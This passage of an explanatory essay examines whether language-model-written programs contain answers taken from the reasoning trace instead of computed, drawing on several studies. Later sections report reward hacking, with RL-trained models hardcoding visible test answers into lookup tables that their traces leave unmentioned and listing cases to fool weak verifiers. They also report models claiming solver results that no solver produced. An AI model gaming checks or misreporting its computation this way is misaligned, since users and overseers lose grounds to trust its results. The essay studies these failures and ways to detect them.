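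Wang and colleagues then audited the most common type of wrong answer from the OR-Tools programs, in which the solver returned a solution that broke the rules of the original problem. They examined the 12 problems with the most such answers, which accounted for 750 of the 837 cases, and traced all 750 to mistranslations. In 38% of the cases, the model had silently dropped one or two constraints from a long description. In another 36%, the program and the checker were based on different interpretations of the output format.

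Some models also seemed to recognise a famous problem and write its standard form without accounting for the details. In the travelling purchaser problem, a shopper must buy a list of goods as cheaply as possible and can skip markets that aren't needed, but one model used the template for a tour that visits every place once.

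## How often do model-written programs contain answers they did not compute?

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A model may solve this puzzle in its reasoning trace before it writes any code. Neither Bob nor Cy can have chair 1, so Ann must have it, and putting Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3 satisfies both rules. The model can then write a program that searches for a seating or one that just prints the seating from the trace, and the two programs can print the same output.

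*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) used this puzzle to define four kinds of program and reported how often three models write each kind. Three of the four kinds contain an *inherited answer*, which is all or part of an answer that the program takes from the trace instead of computing.

### Four kinds of program

For the seating puzzle, a *hardcoded* program could be a single line:

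```
print("Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3")
```

A *partly fixed* program does some computing, but the model has written decisions from the trace into it:

```
ann = 1
for bob, cy in [(2, 3), (3, 2)]:
    if ann < bob:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

The puzzle's rules don't state that Ann has chair 1. The model worked that out in the trace, and the program never tries her in any other chair, so it couldn't correct the mistake if the model had got this wrong.

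An *independent* program searches under all the puzzle's own rules:

```
from itertools import permutations
for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

A *steered* program also searches under all the rules, but the model has arranged the search to return the answer from the trace. The puzzle has a second solution, with Cy in chair 2 and Bob in chair 3. If the model had settled on this solution in its trace, it might make the program try high numbers for Bob first so that the program returns it. The same code would count as independent if the model had chosen that order for another reason, so nobody can identify a steered program without reading the trace.

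A decision counts as inherited only if the model had to solve part of the problem to reach it. Limiting Cy to chairs 2 and 3 merely translates a rule, so it doesn't count.

Real programs follow the same patterns. One task was to plan a day of meetings with friends in San Francisco. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, worked out in its trace when to leave Nob Hill to meet Robert at the Presidio at 11:15. Its program only printed four finished sentences describing this itinerary, which was correct. In another case, the answer was also correct, but the program was partly hard-coded. It added 7 minutes of travel and a 60-minute meeting with Barbara to a 9:00 start, but only for the itinerary the model had already chosen.

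### The experiment and its labels

The researchers gave three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) 100 problems from each of four tasks: finding a time for a meeting, planning a day of meetings across a city, solving logic grid puzzles, and rearranging stacks of blocks. For each problem, GPT-OSS and Qwen wrote one program in Python, an imperative language, and another in a declarative language. DeepSeek used only one language per task, for a total of 2,000 programs across the three models, each with its trace. In most cases the prompt told the model to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it in prose.

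The traces were too long for people to label, so the researchers used another model, Gemma 4, as a judge. It marked every paragraph where the program-writing model did the solver's work by assigning, testing or ruling out values for the particular problem. Restating the problem and designing the code didn't count. The judge then compared each program with its trace and classified the program as one of the four kinds.

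A person who labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing the judge's labels agreed with it on 103. The judge's label for the kind of program matched a reference label in 57 of 60 cases, but this figure is probably optimistic. A second model supplied 20 of the reference labels, and the judge's instructions included examples drawn from them. The person who checked the other 40 programs saw the judge's evidence first.

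The main uncertainty in the count is how many inherited answers the judge missed. The person checked ten Python and Z3 programs that the judge had called independent even though the trace contained a full answer, and agreed with all ten labels. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if one in five such labels were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about 11% of the time.

### Most traces solve the problem, but few programs inherit the answer

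The judge found solver-like work in 85% of the traces. In 77% of all traces, the solver-like paragraphs contained a complete answer. Solver-like work took up 24% of the traces' tokens (word fragments). It averaged 6,123 of 26,572 tokens in DeepSeek traces and 575 of 1,892 in GPT-OSS traces. On the city-meeting problems, the average rose from 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of problems to 10,971 for the largest third, even though solvers are designed for large searches.

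Most of this effort was redundant, because the program then computed the answer again. In one trace, GPT-OSS had to schedule a half-hour meeting for Emily, Melissa and Frank. It checked their calendars and found that only 9:00 to 9:30 worked. It then wrote a program that tried every starting time from 9:00 onwards and found the same slot. When an independent program's output could be compared with a complete answer in the trace, the two were identical in 88% of cases.

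Of the 2,000 programs, 1,791 ran and printed something. The last column of the table covers only programs whose trace contained a complete but wrong answer.

| Kind of program | Number | Share of programs that ran | Correct when the trace was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | 2.6% | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | 88 | 4.9% | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | 28 | 1.6% | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | 90.9% | 27 of 84 |

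In total, 163 programs (9%) contained all or part of an answer they did not compute. If the judge was wrong about one in twenty of the programs it labelled independent, there would be about 80 more.

The rate also varied widely by model and task. GPT-OSS was the only one of the three models to write hardcoded programs, and it wrote all 47 in Python. Forty were for planning city meetings, where they made up 43% of its Python programs that ran. The other seven were for the block task. For another model or task, the rate could therefore be close to zero or close to a half.

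The language seems to matter because it determines how much of the search the model has to design. In Python, the model has to program a search through the possible orders for visiting friends, whereas the solver Z3 handles the order itself. On the city meetings, the share of solver-like traces was 20 percentage points higher in Python than in Z3. GPT-OSS hardcoded none of its Z3 programs for these meetings, though 14 were partly fixed. The gap was only 6 points for finding a meeting time and 3 for logic puzzles.

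Solving the problem in the trace didn't make the final program noticeably more or less accurate. The researchers compared programs written for the same problem, adjusting for model, task and language. When the solver-like share of the trace was 10 percentage points higher, accuracy was 0.7 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2). Programs whose traces contained no solver-like work were correct less often, mainly because 25% of them crashed, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers could not rule out that working through an example helps a model write code that runs.

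### When the trace is wrong

The result of 0 out of 19 is expected, because a hardcoded program that prints a wrong answer must be wrong. The more informative result is that 32% of the independent programs were right even though the model had reached a wrong answer in its trace. A model searching in prose may overlook a possibility, and a program that tries every possibility can correct this.

But 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace, and another 20 were wrong in some other way. One likely reason for the matching errors is that the model misread the problem at the start, as GPT-4 did when it confused "below" with "above" in Pan and colleagues' tests. The same misreading would produce the same wrong answer in both the trace and the program. The researchers also acknowledge that the judge may have missed subtler ways in which some of these programs drew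 on the trace.

Independent search therefore protects against search mistakes much better than against translation mistakes. The figures don't show how much it protects in general, because the groups are small and all the hardcoded programs came from one model.

### Why checking the output is not enough

In the experiment, a validator simulated each itinerary step by step and checked the travel times, the friends' hours and the length of each meeting. It examined only the printed itinerary, so a hardcoded program and an independent one that print the same correct itinerary must get the same score. All 26 hardcoded programs with a correct answer passed, and when the trace's answer was right, programs of each of the four kinds were correct at least 93% of the time.

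A hardcoded answer can be correct, but the program then gives the user no reason to trust it when nobody can check the answer fully. In the city task, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible. A user can easily check that an itinerary is feasible, but can't tell by looking at it whether another would include one more friend. Unlike a hardcoded program, one that searched every possible order would provide evidence that no other itinerary does. The experiment's validator could check whether an itinerary included as many friends as possible only because it had a reference solution.

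The user also can't rerun a hardcoded program for a slightly different case. If Robert's hours change, the user can't update them in the program, because it contains only sentences about the old plan.

### Programs for mathematics

All three models in the 2026 experiment are open because the companies behind closed models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, don't give users the full reasoning trace. Researchers who read only the programs can include closed models, but they can find only the inherited answers that are visible in the code.

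Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, took this approach. They wanted to know whether models use the right mathematics in their programs or reach the answer in some other way. They sorted programs from five models into six classes:

- *Conceptual* programs call a library function for the mathematics, such as one that finds a greatest common divisor.
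- *Primitive* programs need only basic operations because the problem is simple.
- *From-scratch* programs implement a library function themselves.
- *Brute-force* programs try all possible values without using any mathematical insight.
- *Disorganised* programs consist of incoherent steps.
- *No-logic* programs return a result without any steps that lead to it.

Only the no-logic programs, the last class, clearly contain answers they didn't compute. A typical one for the least common multiple of 3 and 2 sets x to 6 and returns x, with a comment explaining what the 6 is. A brute-force program finds its answer by searching.

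The researchers labelled 300 programs by hand and trained a decision tree to classify the rest from features of the code, such as the number of loops and function calls. The tree matched the human labels on 81% of the programs held out for testing. It identified only 68% of the no-logic programs, so its counts for that class may be too low.

Of the programs that StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, wrote for school problems, 16% had no logic. When Al-Khalili and colleagues moved to MATH500, a harder set that includes competition questions, the numbers of brute-force and no-logic programs doubled for all three models they tested. Many of StarCoder2's and Qwen2.5's no-logic programs just returned the answer. GPT-4o-mini often solved the problem in comments, which the interpreter ignores. The table gives the percentage of programs that produced the right answer.

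| Model | School problems, conceptual | School problems, no logic | MATH500, conceptual | MATH500, no logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.5 | 85.7 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.5 | 100 | 48.6 | 62.5 |
| StarCoder2 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 10.0 | 46.1 |

No-logic programs often had higher accuracy than programs that used the relevant mathematics, although GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 wrote few no-logic programs for the school problems. Al-Khalili and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of these answers. Alternatively, a model may write the answer directly when the problem is easy for it. A reader can't tell which happened from the program, because a memorised number looks the same as one the model has just worked out.

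Some programs are also partly fixed in ways the six classes don't show. One example in the labelling guide asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, where one is twice the other. The program sets x to 4 and y to 8, then calls the library function. The program does compute the divisor, but the model had already solved for 4 and 8, which was most of the problem. Such steps also cause errors. Of 20 failed programs from the primitive class written by StarCoder2 and Llama 3.1, eight contained a value that the model had worked out wrongly instead of leaving the calculation to the code.

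### Other evidence of uncomputed answers

Models are especially likely to write programs that don't work out the answer when a question doesn't lend itself to computation. In *Can LLMs Reason in the Wild with Programs?*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked models to write programs for ReClor, which consists of reading questions from law and business school admission tests. Many programs contained the answer as a constant, or had prose reasoning in the comments and then returned a result.

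GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% of these questions correctly. Its score fell to 85% when answers without a program counted as failures, and to 71% when answers with trivial programs did too. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 70% to 38% and then to 24%. Trivial programs therefore accounted for about 14 points for each model, and Gemini's larger drop came mostly from answers without a program. Yang and colleagues identified trivial programs by their low similarity to a reference program, which is a crude test because a sound program written in an unusual way could also be counted as trivial.

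A model can also use code only to check its own guesses. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through the possible expressions. The newer GPT-4o-mini proposed expressions in prose and used code only to evaluate them. Running the code showed that one of them, (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, equals 25. Adding an instruction to use code didn't help, because the models often responded with more code that only checked guesses.

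Reasoning models sometimes write answers directly into programs that are supposed to search for them. Amonkar and colleagues, who compared solving problems directly with writing programs to solve them in 2025, read 160 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about code. In the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself, and sometimes it then copied its solution into the program. One of DeepSeek-R1's trip-planning programs contained a complete itinerary but no constraints or search.

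A model can present an answer as a solver's result when no solver has run. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked five models whether clauses in confidentiality agreements imply certain statements, contradict them, or do neither. The models translated each clause and statement into logic, and the prompt told them to classify the pair by running the solver Z3. When the researchers ran Z3 themselves, it sometimes found neither an implication nor a contradiction where the model had reported one. The rate of these mismatches ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowers the Qwen2.5 rate to 28.6%.

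All five models did this, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model. The figures include only cases in which the model and the solver disagreed, so they miss any answer that the model reached informally and the solver confirmed. Claude's own classifications were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the solver, so a disagreement doesn't mean the model's answer was worse. The translation often left out an assumption that the solver needed. The problem is that a reader would wrongly believe a formal proof supported the model's answer.

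### Warnings, batches and placeholders

*Solver-Like Behavior* tested several ways to stop models from solving problems in the trace. The table shows changes relative to the ordinary prompt on the same problems.

| Remedy | Solver-like tokens per problem | Accuracy, in points | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against precomputing the answer | −23% | +1 | All models, tasks and languages |
| Warning against calculating in the trace | −15% | 0 | All models, tasks and languages |
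| Five problems in one prompt | −62% | −5.9 | Two models, all but the planning language |
| Placeholders for the values | −97% | +2.6 | Two models, two scheduling tasks |

The warnings used an example about wages to contrast working out the pay in prose with describing the calculation for a program. They are easy to add and did not reduce accuracy, but most traces still contained solver-like work. They were better at removing the most obvious cases. On the city meetings task, GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs fell from 40 to none with the first warning and to one with the second. Its partly hardcoded programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second. Some of those written after a warning encoded the problem but still followed an order of friends that the model had chosen in the trace.

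Batching relies on a model being able to design one program structure for several similar problems, whereas in prose it must solve each problem separately. Batching shortened the traces, but it cut reasoning overall by about as much as the solver-like part. Accuracy on the logic puzzles fell by 15 to 26 points. GPT-OSS did better on the scheduling tasks in Python, where batches of ten cut solver-like tokens by 91% and accuracy was 3 points higher than without batching.

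Other researchers have tried to catch programs that do no real computation after the model writes them. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to guide GPT-4o through several attempts at a problem, which uses more tokens than a single attempt. To help the small model, a script scans each program for signs of computation, such as loops, searches and permutations, and gives the program a complexity score. Across 37 tasks, the system scored 86.4 on average with this script and 77.3 without it, where 100 would mean matching the best tested method on every task. A scan like this can flag a program that only prints a constant, but it may miss one that hard-codes part of its answer and still contains plenty of loops.

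Placeholders hide the values from the model while it writes the program. A request for half an hour with Judy and Nicole on Monday becomes a request for a meeting of length D1 with Person1 and Person2 on Day1, between T3 and T5. The prompt lists Person2's other appointments the same way, for example from T4 to T6. The placeholders' numbers are shuffled, so T4 isn't necessarily later than T3. The model has to write the program using these placeholders, and the program receives a table of the real values only when it runs.

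With placeholders, the average number of solver-like tokens fell from 2,820 to 78, and the share of traces containing any fell from 94% to 15%. The true figures may be lower, because a person who checked ten of the remaining paragraphs that the judge had marked as solver-like found that only four were. A model that never sees the times can't hardcode an itinerary, though it could still hardcode part of one by deciding to visit Person2 first.

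The gain in accuracy could be due to chance (its confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 5.9 points), but there was no sign of a loss. GPT-OSS improved most on the city meetings in Python, from 66% to 82%. Of the 28 problems it now got right, 13 previously had a program with an inherited answer.

With this method, GPT-OSS's reasoning traces became 31% shorter, while Qwen's became 54% longer overall and more than three times as long when it was finding a time for a single meeting. In the longest of these traces, Qwen considered problems that values it couldn't see might cause, such as an appointment ending at 24:00. The method also needs problems whose values separate cleanly from their structure, so the researchers used it for the two scheduling tasks but not for the logic puzzles or the blocks.

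## Do programs leak in the same way as concepts?

Engineers can name a concept score "black wings", but nothing forces the score to mean only that. The rules of Python, however, fix what a line of code does. When a program contains `ann = 1`, the interpreter uses exactly the information that the line expresses, so in the strict sense an ordinary program cannot leak. Its reader can still be misled about where the line came from. If the program is for a puzzle, the reader will probably assume that its numbers come from the puzzle and that the code works out the rest. An inherited answer breaks that assumption, and other things in a program can too.

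### Constants

In one of Gao and colleagues' questions, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. How much does she have left? A model could write:

```
money_spent = 15
answer = 23 - money_spent
```

In this invented program, the 23 comes from the question, but the model calculated the 15 itself by multiplying 5 by 3. If it had miscalculated the product as 16, the interpreter would have subtracted 16.

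A model can write an unexplained number into a program without having calculated it beforehand. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime. The model's program returns 0 + 2 instead of 2 + 2. Neither number is in the request, and a person writing this program would probably type them from memory too. Garg and colleagues treat such a digit as one draw from the model's probabilities for the possible digits. Drawing again can repair the program without another call to the model, and raised accuracy by up to 7% on their benchmarks.

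A constant can also record a judgement. One of Gao and colleagues' example programs counts the vegetables in a list that includes potatoes, onions, tables and fridges. It stores the number of each vegetable and adds these numbers to get 7. The quantities come from the question, but whoever wrote the program decided beforehand which items were vegetables, and the program contains no rule for deciding this.

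PDDL, a language for planning problems, cannot express a numerical limit on how someone may stack blocks, so the model has to turn the limit into facts that a planner can track. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* classes such programs as partly fixed but notes that this can be harmless or even necessary. These programs are perhaps the closest equivalent to benign leakage.

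### Search orders and tie-breaks

When a problem has several solutions, the order of the search decides which one the program prints. Take again the meeting that could start at 11:00, 14:00, 15:00 or 16:00:

```
for start in [14, 11, 15, 16]:
    if both_free(start): print(start); break
```

This prints 14. With 11 at the front of the list it would print 11.

In one of the steered programs in *Solver-Like Behavior*, Qwen had to plan a meeting with a friend, Daniel. In its trace, Qwen settled on leaving at 9:00, waiting until 19:00 and meeting him for 75 minutes. The program then tried every possible departure and meeting start time, and broke ties by preferring the earliest of each. Qwen described this tie-breaker as reasonable in the trace, and chose it because it would return the expected itinerary.

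That harmed nobody, but search order would matter more in a program that draws up a hospital rota, where many rotas satisfy the rules and the order decides who works at Christmas. It is also hard to tell from the code whether the order affected the result. A person who checked some of the judge's labels found one program labelled "steered" whose order of actions could not have changed the result, because the problem had only one shortest plan.

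### Calls to other models

The argument that a program cannot leak depends on the interpreter following fixed rules, so it fails if the program can call a neural network. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) describes such a system for answering questions about pictures. A language model, Codex, writes a Python program from the question alone. The program calls ready-made networks that find objects, estimate depth or answer questions.

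One question asks how many muffins each child in a photograph can have for the split to be fair. The program finds the muffins and the children, counts 8 and 2, and divides. A reader can check every step. But the same functions would also allow this invented program:

```
image = ImagePatch(photo)
answer = image.simple_query("How many muffins can each kid have?")
```

Here a network called BLIP-2 answers the whole question, and Python only passes the answer on.

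Some of the published programs lie between these extremes. Another question is what the founder of one car's brand would say to the founder of another's. The program finds the cars, sorts them from left to right, and queries networks for the brands and then the founders. Its last line prompts the language model GPT-3 for what the first founder would say to the second. The interpreter sorts the cars and passes on some names, but GPT-3 writes the answer.

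Surís and colleagues state that their approach guarantees faithfulness by construction. Their own notation suggests a narrower claim. With q for the question, x for the picture, z for the program and r for the result, they write

z = π(q)

r = φ(x, z)

The second stage takes the picture as well as the program, so the result still depends on x even when z is known. The program shows which calls took place and how Python combined their results, but not how each network reached its result. Each call acts as a small concept encoder. A function named `find("muffin")` may respond to paper cases or plates, just as a unit named "wing pattern" may respond to the beak. The modules in neural module networks are trained jointly and may not do what their names suggest. Surís and colleagues did avoid that problem by using networks that others had trained separately.

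On GQA, a set of questions that need several steps, ViperGPT was 48.1% accurate, while BLIP-2, a model that its programs call, was 44.7% accurate when it received the question directly. On questions that need outside knowledge, ViperGPT was 51.9% accurate and BLIP-2 was 45.9% accurate. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) examined where ViperGPT's performance came from. BLIP-2 often did better than the whole system or accounted for most of its performance, yet ViperGPT kept about 84% to 87% of its performance without BLIP-2.

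If most programs had simply passed the question to BLIP-2, removing it should have reduced performance more, unless the programs then passed the question to another network. These figures show that a single call can be nearly as good as the program around it, but not how often a single call answers the whole question.

Programs over tables can have the same structure. Binder, which Gao and colleagues consider perhaps the closest work to their own, embeds language model calls in SQL and SQL-like Python.

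### Names and comments

Python ignores comments, and it doesn't care what a variable is called. This program prints 110:

```
price = 100 + 10  # subtract the discount
print(price)
```

A reader who trusts the comment will misunderstand the program, but the comment does not affect the program's output. It may have influenced the code written after it, because a language model generates each token based on the text so far, including comments.

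Gao and colleagues measured this by changing their prompt's example programs, which the model imitated. The table gives the average share of maths problems solved.

| Style of the example programs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Meaningful names | 71.8% |
| Single letters, with comments | 69.0% |
| Single letters, no comments | 59.0% |
| No program (chain of thought) | 63.1% |

An interpreter would treat the first three styles identically, so the difference in accuracy must come from which programs the model wrote. Without any meaningful text, the model did worse than with no program at all. Results on questions about dates and coloured objects followed the same pattern. Writing the calculation as a single expression, such as `5 + 2 + 2`, also lowered accuracy, from 72.0% to 47.8% on one set of school problems. So the model was partly using the text of the program to work through the problem.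 Codex had no separate reasoning trace, so we can't tell from this experiment whether names and comments matter less to a model that has already written thousands of words of reasoning before it starts the program, though they may.

Comments can also supply constants. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) shows a program that a model wrote to count certain large objects in a picture of coloured shapes. The program sets two counts to 0. A few lines of comments then describe what is in the picture, and the program sets the counts to 2 and 1 and adds them. All of the counting happened in the comments, which the interpreter skips. The program prints 3, but the right answer was 1.

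The table sets each of these routes beside its nearest counterpart in a concept model.

| In a program | In a concept model | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A constant the model worked out | A score that encodes the label | Measured on both sides, with different methods |
| A search order chosen to give a known answer | Digits that vary while the score still rounds to "yes" | Steered programs have been counted; the likeness is an argument |
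| A call to a neural network | The concept encoder | Accuracy measured with and without one network; the likeness is an argument |
| Names and comments | Concept names | Measured in programs; the parallel fails, because a label predictor never receives the names |

### Room for an answer

Naming one of the 200 bird species takes 7.6 bits, and the 112 yes-or-no attributes can carry up to 112. If a program has 300 tokens and each comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is

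300 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 4,983 bits

These upper limits are calculated, not measured, and real programs carry much less information because most strings of tokens aren't valid Python and much of what remains is predictable. Still, one token can carry 16.6 bits, more than twice the number needed to identify the bird.

Engineers can limit how much information concepts can leak by rounding the scores or allowing only a few of them. Penalizing program length could backfire by favouring hardcoding, since the shortest program for a question is usually the one that prints the answer. A penalty on each feature shown has a similar effect on the selectors that Jethani and colleagues studied.

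The ceiling starts to matter when one program has to handle many inputs. Suppose the answers are yes or no and follow no pattern. A 300-token program can store at most 4,983 of them, and fewer in practice, because a lookup table needs several tokens for each entry. That is enough for eight inputs but not for a million, so a program that gets a million answers right must compute at least some of them instead of storing them all.

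### In plain sight

The information that leaks through a concept score is in decimal places that few people look at. A program that treats 0.10 differently from 0.03 needs a line such as `if score > 0.05`, which anyone can see. If the program doesn't call any neural networks, a patient reader can therefore find everything in it that affects its output, though not always the reason it is there.

One could flag any constant in a program that doesn't appear in the question. This would catch the 15 in the bagel program. But it would also flag the 12 in a good program that converts years to months, and it would miss `ann = 1`, because the puzzle mentions chair 1.

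Even a number copied from the question can have a mixed origin. In the problem where GPT-OSS had to find half an hour for Emily, Melissa and Frank, Frank did not want to meet after 9:30. That could mean the meeting must start by 9:30 or end by then. In its trace, the model went back and forth between the two readings, found the 9:00 slot, and then decided to require an end by 9:30 "to be safe". The 9:30 in the program therefore came from the question, but the model chose the stricter reading after finding its answer, which a reader couldn't learn from the program alone. Melissa was busy at 9:30, so the choice made no difference. The judge reasonably labelled the program independent.

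### What training rewards

Joint training directly rewards leakage, but prompting an already trained language model does not. The model writes a program and the interpreter runs it, but the result does not change the model's weights.

But the language model was trained earlier, often by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on a program's output, the pressure resembles that of joint training.

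In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model faulty programs to repair. Each prompt included tests with their expected results, and the reward depended on passing those visible tests. The model soon passed nearly all of them. Its success rate on hidden tests of the same programs levelled off at about 32%, while the share of solutions that were lookup tables rose.

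In one example, the program was supposed to check whether a small pattern occurs in a larger grid. The prompt listed eight tests and warned against hardcoding them. The trained model's "repaired" program checked whether the input was one of the eight and returned the stored "Yes" or "No". Its reasoning trace discussed empty input and invalid formats but did not mention the stored answers. After ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed the strategy. A 12-billion-parameter version of the model behaved the same way.

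With inherited answers, the model solves the problem in the trace, and the program may show no sign of this. In this case, the table was in the program and the trace didn't mention it. An inspector who reads only the trace or only the program will miss one of these problems.

Jia and colleagues also tried to make the trace more like a bottleneck. Ideally, someone who knows the trace should learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt:

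I(prompt; answer | trace) ≈ 0

A concept bottleneck is designed so that the input affects the answer only through the concept scores, which play the role of the trace. One method, Update Mask, cuts the direct connection from the prompt to the answer while training updates the weights. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only the words of the trace contribute directly to the update. Both methods made the lookup tables appear in the traces much more often, but neither removed the reason for the shortcut, and the models kept writing the tables.

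Unlike in program-aided reasoning, the prompt in this experiment contained the answers to the tests, so the model could build its table by copying them. The experiment shows that rewarding outputs can lead a model to fill programs with stored answers, but it doesn't show that the same reward makes a model solve a puzzle in its trace and then write a program that prints the solution.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) provides evidence from a task where the model must find a rule, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. Models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed the individual trains and their directions instead, which a checker accepts if it tests the rule only on the given trains. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, did not take this shortcut. This difference could have other causes,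 but in the paper's controlled training runs, training with the weak checker produced the shortcut and training with a stricter one eliminated it.

The effect of training pressure has been measured for programs and rules, as it has for concepts. Whether the two effects are the same phenomenon is a matter of argument, but I think a plausible argument needs only the premise that training on the final output alone leaves the content of the intermediate concepts, programs or rules free to drift towards whatever produces that output.

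Programs can contain ready-made answers even without reward. When Stein and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to write programs for problems suited to computation, more than half of the programs had a hardcoded result. That is far above the 9% with inherited answers in *Solver-Like Behavior*, but the models, tasks and definitions differ. Stein and colleagues blame the lack of any specification for the program. The prompt doesn't prevent the model from solving the problem directly and then writing code that contains the answer.

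Their remedy is a checker that combines a language model with an interpreter and sends faulty programs back for revision. It cut the number of hardcoded programs by up to 75.6%. Accuracy rose by only 5.2 points on 1,138 questions where the new method replaced a hardcoded answer, compared with 20 points where it repaired a syntax error. Such a checker works best on models whose programs aren't built to evade it, and earlier research cited in *Solver-Like Behavior* found that training against a monitor can make such behaviour harder to detect.

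### Correcting a concept and rerunning a program

Correcting a concept removes any other information its score contained. Rerunning a program on changed inputs leaves any stored answer in place, but that answer is out of date because the problem has changed.

If the bagels now cost $4 each, a program that multiplies the price by five and subtracts the result from 23 prints 3. The program with `money_spent = 15` has no price to change, so it still prints 8.

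Gao and colleagues relied on this property to build a harder set of maths problems. They replaced a number in each question with a much larger one. For the 71% of questions that their method had already solved, they got the new reference answer by putting the larger number into the existing program and running it again. This assumes that a program that gave the right answer computed it properly. They checked 25 programs by hand and found no faults, which is encouraging, but if one program in ten were faulty, a sample of 25 would still contain none about 7% of the time.

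The hidden tests in Jia and colleagues' experiment apply the same idea on a larger scale, and the gap between nearly 100% and 32% shows how much such tests can reveal. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* applies the idea to rules, checking the same model output on the original task and on a logically equivalent version. Renaming the trains, for example, breaks a list of named trains but not a rule about red cars. The stricter checker that eliminated the shortcut in training used this test.

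Rerunning a program with new values doesn't catch every problem. A steered program passes because it really does search. A partly fixed program passes whenever the fixed decision also suits the new values. Rerunning also can't reveal a misreading of the question or a neighbourhood's influence on the bank's loan rule. To reveal that influence, the model has to write a new program for a changed application, which tests the translation step instead of the program. The closest equivalent for concepts is to alter part of a photograph and check whether the scores change, as Raman and colleagues did.

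### Writing a program without the values

Placeholders removed nearly all solver-like work from the traces on two scheduling tasks, and information theory explains why they must also keep answers out of the programs. Divide a problem into its structure s and its values v. For a meeting, the structure is who has appointments on which day, and the values are the actual names and times. The model sees only s, so its program z can depend on s and on the chance involved in generating text, but not on v:

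I(z; v | s) = 0

Someone who already knows the structure learns nothing about the values from the program. By the data processing inequality, it also follows that

I(z; v) ≤ I(s; v)

so the program carries no more information about the values than the structure does. This follows from how the experiment hides the values, however capable the model is. A concept encoder can't work under the same restriction, because it has to look at the bird to see whether its wings are black. ViperGPT's program writer can. It never sees the picture, so its programs can't contain hardcoded facts from the picture, though the networks they call can still supply a ready-made answer.

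One program therefore has to serve every set of values with the same structure. If eight starting times are equally likely to be right, a program that always prints the same one will be right one time in eight. To do better, it has to use the real values. In the experiment, these came as a list with one entry per placeholder and no timetable, so the program also had to contain the information about who was busy when.

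The same reasoning applies to the bank. If a placeholder replaces the neighbourhood, the neighbourhood cannot influence the rule that the model writes, unless something in the structure reveals it, such as the number of earlier addresses. The experiment covered only scheduling, so it did not test this use of placeholders.

Structure can reveal more than one might expect. In the problem with Judy and Nicole, the working day runs from T3 to T5, and Nicole's first appointment from T3 to T2. Because both start at T3, the model can infer that Nicole is busy when the day begins and that no meeting can start then. The prompt also states that every appointment ends after it starts and all times fall within one day.

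In a logic puzzle, the structure alone determines the answer. With the names hidden in the earlier example of three people and three chairs, Person1 must sit to the left of Person2, and Person3 may not have the first chair. The model can still work out that Person1 has the first chair and write that into the program. The equation holds but doesn't prevent this leak, because s contains all the clues that determine the answer.

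Questions that depend on the meaning of words cause the opposite problem. If "potato" becomes Item1, the model can't decide whether to count it as a vegetable. The program would have to decide when it runs, probably by calling a neural network, which would bring back the opaque step that placeholders were supposed to remove.

Somebody also has to separate the values from the structure. The researchers could do this for benchmark problems with regular wording. For ordinary questions the obvious candidate is another language model, and Stein and colleagues' system works roughly like this. A model c first turns the question or picture x into structured data, and a program P computes the answer from that data:

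y = P(c(x))

This has the form of a concept bottleneck, with structured data in place of the concept scores, and that data could already contain the answer. The model that writes the program P also sees the input x, so it could hardcode the answer in P too. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion into structured data is not guaranteed to be faithful.
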